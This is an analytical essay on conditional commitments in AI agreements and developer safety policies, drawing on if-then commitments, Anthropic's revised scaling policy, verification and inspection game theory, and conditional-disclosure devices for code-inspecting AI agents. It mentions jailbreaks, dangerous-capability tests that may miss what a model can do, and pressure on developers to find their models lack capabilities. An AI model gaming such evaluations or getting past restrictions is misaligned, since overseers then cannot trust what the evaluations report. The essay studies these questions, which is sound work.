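# Conditional commitments in AI agreements when one side cannot check the condition

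## What a conditional commitment is, and why one side may be unable to check the condition

A conditional commitment is a promise whose obligation starts, changes or ends when a stated condition is met. Governments write such promises into arms-control treaties, and companies write them into contracts. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have also included them in their published safety policies. In the invented example used here, state A promises to keep its AI training below an agreed size for as long as state B does the same.

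A's limit on training is the obligation that switches, and it depends on the trigger, which is B going over the limit. B knows whether it has done so because its own engineers run the computers. A has to judge from outside, using satellite pictures of data centres, records of chip purchases, estimates of power use and perhaps an informant. A can learn roughly how much computing B owns from most of these sources, but much less about what B does with it.

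The clause is missing two parts, and a dispute would probably start with one of them. The first is the deciding party, who has the right to say whether the trigger has occurred. If A has that right, A can leave on a suspicion or a pretext. If B has it, A will hardly ever get out, because B would have to admit its own violation. A neutral body could decide instead, but only on evidence that someone can give it. The second is the default, which is what A must do while the question is open. A may have to keep its limit until someone proves a violation, or it may be free to suspend the limit on the day it complains. A long dispute hurts A under the first rule and B under the second.

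B has presumably made the same promise in return. If A wrongly concludes that B has cheated (a false alarm) and starts a large training run, that run is a real violation and releases B from its promise. A single false alarm can therefore end an agreement that both states were keeping. If A instead fails to notice that B has cheated (a missed violation), A is left holding back alone.

B's breach is a releasing trigger, which ends A's obligation. An activating trigger starts an obligation, as in "A will limit its training once B does". Both clauses depend on what B is doing, and if everyone could see that, the choice between them would mostly affect who moves first. If A cannot see it and the default is to leave things as they are, A stays under its limit with a releasing trigger and stays free of one with an activating trigger. The choice also affects what A is tempted to do, since A gains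 by claiming that a releasing trigger has occurred but by failing to notice an activating one.

### Seeing a fact and proving it

A fact is observable if a party can see it, and verifiable if that party can show it to the other side, or to a third party, well enough to settle a dispute. Suppose A has an informant inside one of B's data centres who reports a training run over the limit. A has now more or less observed the violation, but it cannot prove it without exposing the informant, and B will call the report a fabrication. The informant's word may be enough if the agreement lets A decide for itself whether B has complied, but A cannot use it if a tribunal decides.

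Even if B is keeping its limit, it may also be unable to show this without opening its data centres and exposing any military or commercial secrets they hold. B would then make the same declaration whether it was complying or cheating.

Who sees the fact depends on what kind of fact it is.

| Who sees the fact | Example of a trigger | What others have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The party making the promise | Its own AI model passes a capability threshold | That party's test reports, and tests by outsiders if it gives them access |
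| The other party | That party stops keeping its own limit | Declarations, satellite pictures, chip purchases, informants |
| Neither party fully | A model could do something dangerous that no test has yet brought out | Indirect tests, which both sides can read differently |

### If-then commitments

The capability trigger, in the table's first row, entered AI policy in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2024 he explained it to a general audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (he credits the name "if-then commitments" to another paper). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if necessary until they are.

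In his worked example, the "if", which he calls a tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the notes he roughly imagines someone with a college education, no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above, say, 10 percent. The "then" requires the developer to release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone holding a copy could run) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

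This is an activating trigger, and part of its appeal is political. People who expect the capability very soon and people who expect it never to arrive can support the same text, because the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have now adopted similar frameworks.

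The company making the promise is much better placed than anyone else to tell whether its model has the capability, but even the company cannot tell reliably. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they can make a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes the substitutes, which range from laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in pathogen to question sets on chemistry and biology. The question sets are cheap, and in 2024 they were the most common kind of test. They support only the inference that a model that fails the easy task would probably fail the hard one. A model that passes might still be useless to a real attacker, or might have memorised similar problems, and a model that fails might pass with different prompts, further training or better tools. Karnofsky thinks nobody will ever fully rule out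 a tripwire capability.

Developers tried to deal with this by designing their tests to give early warning. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and to leave a sixfold margin below the level that worried it. It dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

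Whether a model has reached a capability trigger can be unclear even to the company that owns it. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that more than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the gap between those two findings a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. A clause that applies "if the model has capability X" doesn't settle what should happen during that period unless it also includes a default.

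Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the drafting of its current policy, so he is judging his own side, and outsiders can't easily check his judgement. His account of the pressure is more believable because admitting to it doesn't make the company look good, though it does help his case for changing the policy.

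The 2024 primer also allowed for an escape clause. Karnofsky suggested that a developer might reserve the right to stop complying if a rival that ignored such commitments came close to building more capable models. METR's suggested wording was stricter. The developer would need strong reason to think that others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models, would have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and would then have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. In both versions, after one trigger activates the obligation, a second can release the developer from it. The first depends on the developer's own model, but the second depends on a competitor's unreleased work, which is harder for the developer to observe.

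Since then, the rival's conduct has become central to the commitment rather than only an escape clause. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For some situations, it has also added what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only in stated circumstances concerning rival developers. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those circumstances hold.

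The change angered people who had taken the earlier text as binding. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that nobody has committed to pausing under condition X if they can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that he had always written about escape clauses and had always expected the policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. The 2024 primer supports what he says about his own record, but I think his reply doesn't answer the critic's objection, which is about the structure of the commitment. If a company observes the trigger, decides whether it has occurred and can also amend the commitment, it has given outsiders only a statement of intent. Such a statement can still change what the company does. Karnofsky credits the old policy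 with a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached. That effect came from embarrassment and internal coordination, and it gives a competitor no reason to rely on the promise.

A developer can hold back without any trigger. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next frontier model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Rivals may welcome the delay, but the announcement gives them no rule for predicting the next one.

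### The fear of holding back alone

Suppose that A would rather both states limit their training than neither, but most fears limiting its own while B pulls ahead. An unconditional promise exposes A to that risk, while making no promise gives up joint restraint. A conditional promise is an attempt to get joint restraint without the exposure, but it protects A only if A discovers a breach soon enough to catch up.

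Companies reason similarly. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The policy itself argues more fully that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen.

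A conditional promise can also influence B, but only if B wants joint restraint too. Karnofsky doubts that this holds among AI companies. He rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. But players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would exploit a pause too, so his objection works only if those companies also prefer an open race to a joint slowdown. If they do, "we will if you will" gives them no reason to slow down. He names no companies, so the claim is hard to assess from outside.

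### An invented example: one alarm, two conclusions

Even when both sides want restraint, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is violating the limit in any given period. It has a monitoring system, say satellites and power readings, that sounds an alarm in 70% of the periods in which B violates and in 10% of those in which B complies. Over 100 periods A would expect 20 violations, 14 of them with an alarm, and 80 periods of compliance, 8 of them with an alarm. So 14 of the 22 alarms are genuine:

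P(violation, given an alarm) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

Silence is also informative, though less so. Of the 78 silent periods, 6 contain a violation, so silence lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to about 8%.

Whether A should now release itself from its limit depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. Suppose A loses 10 units if it holds back while B cheats, and 4 if it releases itself while B complies, because the agreement is lost and a race follows. If *p* is the probability of a violation, the expected loss is 10*p* from holding and 4(1 − *p*) from releasing. Releasing has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds 4/14, or about 29%, so A should release at 64% and hold after silence, when *p* is 8%.

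Suppose an observer accepts all of this, including the alarm's error rates and the costs, but initially thought a violation only 5% likely. The observer might be an ally of both states or a member of a panel set up to decide the matter. After the same alarm, this observer would put the probability of a violation at 0.035 / 0.130, or about 27%. That is just under the threshold, so the observer would tell A to keep its limit.

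Neither has made an error. They started with different estimates of the odds of a violation, and an alarm of this quality multiplies either estimate by seven. With these payoffs, anyone who initially puts the probability of a violation above about 5.4% will want to release after an alarm, and anyone who puts it above about 55% will want to release even without one. The monitoring system therefore affects the decision only for people who start between those two figures, and rivals with a bad history may fall outside that range.

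They could also disagree about how much harm a wrongful release would do. Someone who rated that harm at 20 instead of 4 would want a probability of 67% before acting, and so would hold even on A's figure of 64%. B's claim of innocence will not change A's estimate much, because B would make it whether or not it was true. Audits or repeated alarms might bring the estimates closer together, but they would take time and resources. Until then, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. If A decides, the agreement ends after this alarm. If the observer decides, A must keep limiting its training while believing there is a 64% chance that it is the only one doing so.

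## What theory says can be enforced when only one side knows the fact

A cannot replace alarms by asking B after each period whether it kept its limit. B wants A to hold back either way, so it would always say yes, and A would learn nothing.

The argument assumes that making a false report is no harder or riskier for B than making a true one, and that B prefers A's restraint whether or not the report is true. It is weaker if, for example, officials who sign a false declaration risk prison when a defector exposes them, because some may then refuse to sign.

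Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between two parties, one of whom has a varying income that the other can see only through an audit. He proved that the payment must be the same for every income at which the contract calls for no audit. Otherwise the party who knows the income would act as if it were whichever unaudited income required the smallest payment. Likewise, if only B can see a clause's trigger and nobody checks it, the clause is unconditional in practice, so A holds back in every period or in none.

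### Audits and inspections

An audit lets the payment depend on the hidden income, but audits cost money, so Townsend asked when a contract should call for one. He assumed that an audit always reveals the true income, and that the party with the hidden income pays for the audit and decides whether to request it. That party will request one only if the payment after the audit, plus the cost of the audit, is less than the fixed payment. Under some further assumptions, the best contract calls for an audit only when income is low, which is roughly how a loan works. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower declares bankruptcy.

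The same arrangement would suit a developer that wants relief from an obligation. Suppose it has promised expensive safeguards for any model above a capability threshold. It could apply the safeguards to every model without proving anything, or claim that a particular model falls below the threshold and submit it to outside tests. If the tests were reliable, the developer would gain nothing from a false claim, and nobody would have to pay to test the other models.

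Checking B's promise to A in this way is more burdensome, because B wants A's restraint in every period and would have to open its data centres in every period to earn it. Townsend's remedy for such burdens is a random audit. In his example with two possible incomes, a party who claims the low one faces an audit with a probability below one, and forfeits everything if the audit exposes a lie. That threat keeps him honest with fewer audits, so both parties can do better than they would if audits were certain. Townsend admits that this limits the force of his results about fixed audits. He adds that if the loss could be bad enough, the probability of an audit could be very close to zero. It could not be zero, because a liar would then face no risk of the loss.

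A simple inspection game, again with invented numbers, shows how often A would have to look. B gains *g* from a violation that A fails to detect, loses *P* if A detects it, and gets nothing extra from complying. If A detects a violation with probability *d*, B's expected gain from cheating is (1 − *d*)*g* − *dP*. B therefore complies once

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *P*)

For *g* = 3 and *P* = 12, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. If an inspection finds half of the violations, inspectors have to visit in more than 40% of periods. If the penalty were 2, the threshold would rise to 60%, and the same inspectors could not reach it even by visiting in every period.

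A also has to keep inspecting when it expects to find nothing. Suppose an inspection costs A 1 and finding a violation is worth 20 to it. If B always complied, A would save money by not inspecting, but then B would cheat. When neither can commit in advance, the only equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side can improve on alone) has both acting at random. A inspects in 40% of periods, which leaves B indifferent between cheating and complying. B cheats in 10% of periods, which leaves A indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. With a 0.5 chance of finding a violation if there is one, an inspection is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 on average, the same as its cost.

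Raising the penalty to 27 would halve the inspections A needs, to 20% of periods, but B would still cheat in 10% of periods, because B's cheating rate depends only on A's costs and benefits. To stop the cheating, A has to commit to an inspection rate slightly above the threshold. A treaty could do this by fixing a quota of inspections or by giving the job to an inspectorate with its own budget.

States cannot set *P* at whatever level they like, since no court will impose it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a deal in which the penalty comes mainly from losing the deal. By coincidence they also call the monitoring state A and the state that might arm B. In each period B can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. B's compliance is worth its while only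 if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

Here δ is the weight both states give to the next period, and *S* is what the deal saves them together by avoiding arming and conflict. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and *V* is what B gets if A catches it cheating and the deal collapses. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward A could withdraw, multiplied by the chance that A detects the cheating. A cannot promise B more than *S*, because A would then do better without the deal. A heavier penalty therefore can't always make up for poor monitoring.

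Some limits need closer monitoring than others, because the inequality requires a larger τ the faster B could arm and the more it would gain. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state proficient in nuclear technology would need less monitoring under a limit of a hundred weapons than under a limit of zero, because cheating would shift the balance of power less.

### Proof that B offers freely

Inspections might be unnecessary if B could easily prove its compliance. Suppose B could give A an unforgeable record of the size of its largest training run. If B had used only half its allowance, it would hand over the record, since A might otherwise suspect it of using much more. Once A expected this, it would suspect from B's silence that B had used more than half. If B had used 70%, it would then want to show that it had not used 90%, and the same reasoning would apply at each level up to the limit.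 In the end, B would have a reason to keep quiet only if it had exceeded the limit, so A could treat silence as an admission.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) derived this result for a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does, and who can conceal data but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this effect unravelling, and its other founding paper is Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

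For an AI agreement, unravelling would justify a strict default under which A may treat B as in breach until B proves otherwise. But A has to be sure that B could prove its compliance if it had complied. Suppose B violates the agreement in 20 of 100 periods and can prove its compliance in only half of the other 80. B is then silent in 60 periods, 20 of which are violations, so silence raises the probability of a violation from 20% to only 33%. If B could prove its compliance in 90% of the 80 periods, silence would raise it to 71%.

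*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists this uncertainty and the cost of disclosing among the known reasons why unravelling fails. It also shows that unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free and everyone knows that it is possible.

In an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's model of war, country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2 without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 rejects the offer and fights. A strong country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then launch a sneak attack there. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess the place, and it would not attack because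 it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though it could have proved its strength.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of cases in which the informed side does not want everything known. One of its motivating examples is an agent whose employer, if fully informed, would offer only the least the agent would accept. The paper proves that some equilibria give the informed side as much as it could get by committing in advance to a disclosure rule. In other equilibria, it does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose. A state might therefore rationally avoid acquiring the means to prove its own compliance if it expected others to demand the proof and then use it against the state.

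### When monitoring weakens the side that opens up

Coe and Vaynman apply this problem mainly to arms control. They start with a case where it does not arise, in which inspections reveal only whether B is complying. A deal would then always be possible, however much B could gain by cheating. With good enough access, A would discover any cheating at once and could respond at least as well as if it had never made the deal. Meanwhile, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

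Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. B must therefore be open enough that A would probably detect cheating, but not so open that A would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. If the least openness that satisfies A is more than the most that is safe for B, no agreement is possible.

Those levels depend on the activity and on what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production happens in a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Making weapons is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more of its secrets to reach the same confidence. When a technology also has civilian uses, it is harder to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use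 Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses to some degree, and that states do not want to give up the civilian ones.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the access in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. However, Iraq had other reasons to resist inspectors, so the case does not isolate the effect of its fear of exposure. For years after the war it hid most of its biological weapons programme, and it planned to resume its banned programmes once sanctions ended.

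Coe and Vaynman trace the failure to A's inability to promise credibly that it won't exploit what it sees. B keeps its arming secret because it fears A would exploit what it learned. Better inspection technology therefore helps only if it reveals less about everything besides arming, or if something holds A to its promise.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

The inspections in these models can miss a violation, but they never report one that did not happen. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, allowed for false alarms in a model of a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. The price also depends on demand, which fluctuates at random, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated by producing too much or only that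 demand fell.

The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces makes more money at once but also makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the extra risk just offsets the extra profit from a slightly higher output.

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can infer this, so when the price falls they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored the low price, each firm would have reason to overproduce from then on. Each firm is willing to join the price war because it would gain nothing by restricting its output while the others compete.

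Green and Porter illustrate the drawback with a hypothetical industry that shares weekly prices. In a normal week, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. The industry has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, even though no one has broken the agreement. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. This is some evidence that the mechanism operates outside the model, but Green and Porter chose the case because it met their assumptions well, and they call the model's direct applicability "severely limited".

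The result conflicts with the advice that A should release itself whenever a violation seems likely enough. If B complies because it fears A's response to an alarm, and A knows this, A should conclude that any alarm is false. But if A then ignores alarms, B has no reason to comply. A clause that relies on deterrence must therefore trigger the response whenever there is an alarm, whether or not A believes B is guilty. The response should also have an end date, because a false alarm that suspends the limits for a few months does much less damage than one that destroys the agreement.

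The best cartel in the model aims for less than the full monopoly profit. Its members produce somewhat more than a monopolist would, which leaves them less to gain by cheating, so they can manage with fewer or shorter price wars. A and B might similarly do better with a looser limit than they would choose if monitoring were perfect.

### One alarm or two

An agreement can reduce false alarms by requiring confirmation. Suppose A has two monitoring systems, each as accurate as the one in the earlier example, and their errors are independent. If A acts only when both sound an alarm, the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The detection rate also falls, from 70% to 49%, so A misses about half of the violations. Acting when either system sounds an alarm raises both rates.

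The choice affects how severe the response has to be. Suppose B gains 3 from a violation whether or not A responds. To deter B, the penalty times the increase in B's chance of suffering it must be at least 3. With one alarm, that chance rises from 10% to 70% when B cheats, so the penalty must be at least 3/0.6, or 5. Even if B complies, it suffers this penalty in one period out of ten, an average loss of 0.5 per period.

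| A responds when | False alarms | Violations detected | Smallest penalty that deters B | Average cost per period to a B that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its only system sounds | 10% | 70% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| either of two systems sounds | 19% | 91% | 4.2 | 0.79 |
| both of two systems sound | 1% | 49% | 6.3 | 0.06 |

If punishment requires both alarms, the penalty must be a quarter larger than with one alarm, but a compliant B loses only an eighth as much to false alarms. The economist David Pearce argued more generally in 1992 that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is usually wasteful, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces the passage.

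The two-alarm rule might also settle the disagreement between A and the observer who started out less suspicious. After two alarms, A would put the probability of a violation at 92% and the observer at 72%. With the payoffs used earlier, both would favour release.

These benefits depend on the errors being independent. Two systems that both infer training from a data centre's power use could be wrong for the same reason, and the second would then add little. The larger penalty must also be available, and in Coe and Vaynman's model the value of the deal limits its size. Deterrence also doesn't help A if its rival will cheat regardless. If A mostly fears holding back alone, it may accept more false alarms in return for the higher detection rate.

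### When each side sees different signals

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a price war should start and end. A and B have no shared signal. If A suspends its limit after an alarm that B can't see, B can't tell whether A is carrying out the agreed response or breaking the agreement. B may then retaliate, and A will see the retaliation as a second offence.

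A also has a reason to hide the alarm. It expects that B has complied and knows that B is unaware of the alarm, so it can avoid the trouble of a suspension by carrying on as before. B can foresee this, which weakens the threat meant to make B comply.

In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, studied repeated games with private signals of this kind and let the players announce what they had seen. The announcements create a public record on which the players can base punishments. But this brings back the problem of bare reports, since a player might invent a signal or suppress one. The solution in both papers is to arrange the rewards so that a player gains nothing by misreporting.

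Enforcement is easier with at least three players, because whatever the accused player loses can go to someone other than the accuser. With only A and B, either A profits from accusing B, and its accusations lose their value as evidence, or the penalty benefits neither. Paying the penalty to a third state or an international fund would avoid this waste without rewarding the accuser. But few of the things that AI rivals would want to take from each other could be transferred this way. For example, A's freedom to train larger models is valuable to A because it harms B's position.

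### Devices that disclose on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what would become possible if each side could read and rely on the other's commitments. They have in mind AI agents that negotiate for people and can inspect each other's code. They present their result as an upper limit on cooperation without a trusted third party, and they say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the necessary abilities.

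The theory starts with the commitment game, in which players choose commitments before they act. A one-sided promise cannot produce mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes in its review of these games, but a promise that depends on the other player's promise can. In a version that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate, and a player who switches to any other program meets defection.

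In 2013, Françoise Forges extended commitment games to players with private information. Her players could make claims about that information but could not prove them, so an agreement worked only if nobody would gain by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton let players prove their claims and set conditions for doing so.

Each player in the game first learns a private fact about itself, called its type. Country 2's type, for example, is the strength of its army and the location of its weak point. All the players then submit devices at the same time. Each device reads the other devices, then determines which players its owner discloses its type to and what action its owner takes.

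In this equilibrium, a device discloses its owner's type only to players who have submitted the agreed devices. If everyone has done so, the devices carry out the agreed outcome, which can depend on all the types. If one player has submitted something else, the other devices share their owners' types with each other but not with that player, and punish that player. This secrecy can be essential, because a player who knew the others' types might be able to avoid the worst of the punishment.

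By the theorem, this can support any outcome that meets two conditions. The outcome must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions produces it. It must also give every player, whatever its type, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it as hard as they could. The proof is that a player who submits a different device is punished, and by the second condition does no better than under the agreed outcome. Every equilibrium also meets both conditions, so the theorem describes all the equilibrium outcomes.

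That set includes every efficient outcome, meaning every outcome that cannot be changed to benefit one player without hurting another. In the war example, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 used its device to rule out the sneak attack and offer a division that matched the strength the inspectors found. Because war harms both countries, there is a division that both prefer to fighting. With the device, country 1 can make the promise that the monitoring state cannot make in Coe and Vaynman's account.

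The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur. Two sides that both want a deal could still submit incompatible devices, each hoping for better terms, and each device would then treat the other side as a deviator. The players also need to agree at the outset on how likely each type is, and to share a random signal they can use to coordinate. Rivals who start with different suspicions, like A and the observer, do not meet the first requirement.

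A more practical difficulty is that the theorem's devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreed set. A program that behaved identically but had different code would trigger the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to what other programs do. It builds on an earlier one by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

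DiGiovanni and Clifton's version checks whether the other programs disclose their types and then whether they play their part. It cooperates if they do and punishes if they don't. All copies use the same random signal to decide when to cooperate unconditionally, so they do so together. A cheat can exploit those occasions, but its expected gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. For ε = 1%, that limit is about 2% of the largest payoff.

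Making ε smaller reduces what a cheat can gain but lengthens the simulation. The proof that the programs stop relies on the unconditional step occurring at two successive levels of simulation. With ε = 1%, the chance of this at any given pair of levels is one in 10,000, so the simulations could run thousands of levels deep, and the proof doesn't guarantee that they end in a useful time.

Each side would also have to show that the code it has shared controls its behaviour. Sharing the code could reveal the secret that the program is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computing environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something that another agent's device has refused to disclose. *Learning to Negotiate via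 Voluntary Commitment* says that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different implementations may not be compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton also raise the compatibility problem and conclude that developers might have to coordinate in advance.

The game-theoretic model fits some AI triggers better than others. A type is a fact about a player that is already settled when the game begins, such as whether its AI model has a dangerous capability. By contrast, B decides whether to train above the limit, and in the game the device makes that decision for B and carries it out. No such device runs a state's data centres, so B's officials could submit the agreed text and then order a larger training run.

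Disclosures in the model are also assumed to be true, so a player can reveal its type or withhold it but cannot present a false one. Conditional disclosure can therefore make B willing to give proof it would otherwise withhold, but B must already have a way to give that proof. If B could forge its training records, A would again have only B's word that it had complied.

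## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic has made a promise similar to the ones A and B made to each other, but no competitor has signed anything in return. Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes three scenarios concerning competitors and what Anthropic would do in each. Competitors don't have to tell Anthropic whether a scenario applies.

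A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met either if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress doubles, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If an ordinary year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, it multiplies "effective" computing by 9, and a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

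| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must then do | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed | It no longer believes it has a significant lead |
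| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does | It judges that it has caught up |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying | It matches the safeguard |

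The duty to delay when in the lead can last only while the lead is significant, although it sounds the most demanding. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and regards anything under two months as insignificant. If its rivals keep working at their usual pace, the duty ends after about three months, even if the safety argument has not improved. Making that argument could easily take longer. Anthropic would have to show that neither outsiders backed by leading states nor its own insiders, up to the chief executive, could use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would also have to show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at around the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

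The condition for starting the duty is also stricter than the condition for ending it. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has that lead, so a persuasive rumour about a rival's new model might be enough to end it.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is hard to establish because it covers every relevant competitor. Suppose there are three, and Anthropic is 90% sure of each one's safety argument. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only 73% sure of all three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To be 90% sure of all three, it would need to be about 97% sure of each. A single careless company close to the frontier also rules out the scenario.

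General upleveling asks less of Anthropic, and it is closer to how the company hopes safety practices will spread, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals could overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

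### What happens when Anthropic cannot tell

Anthropic can test its rivals' released models and read what they publish. To apply Appendix A, it also needs to know about their unreleased models, their schedules and how good their security is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and says it will then rely on its own judgement.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model. Its duty to delay then depends both on its rivals and on what it knows about them:

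| The true position of its rivals | Anthropic has the required evidence | Anthropic lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to such a model | It must delay as needed | No duty to delay |
| Some are close, and all of those have strong protections | It must match them, delaying if necessary | No duty to delay |
| Some are close, and at least one has weak protections | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

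Both scenarios that can require a delay apply only when their triggers are met, so Anthropic has no duty to delay while it is uncertain whether they are. If it is ahead but can't be sure of it, Appendix A allows it to proceed as if it were in a close race. This gives the company little reason to investigate its rivals, since the findings could only create an obligation or change nothing. It has commercial reasons to study them anyway, but it does not have to look for evidence that would slow it down.

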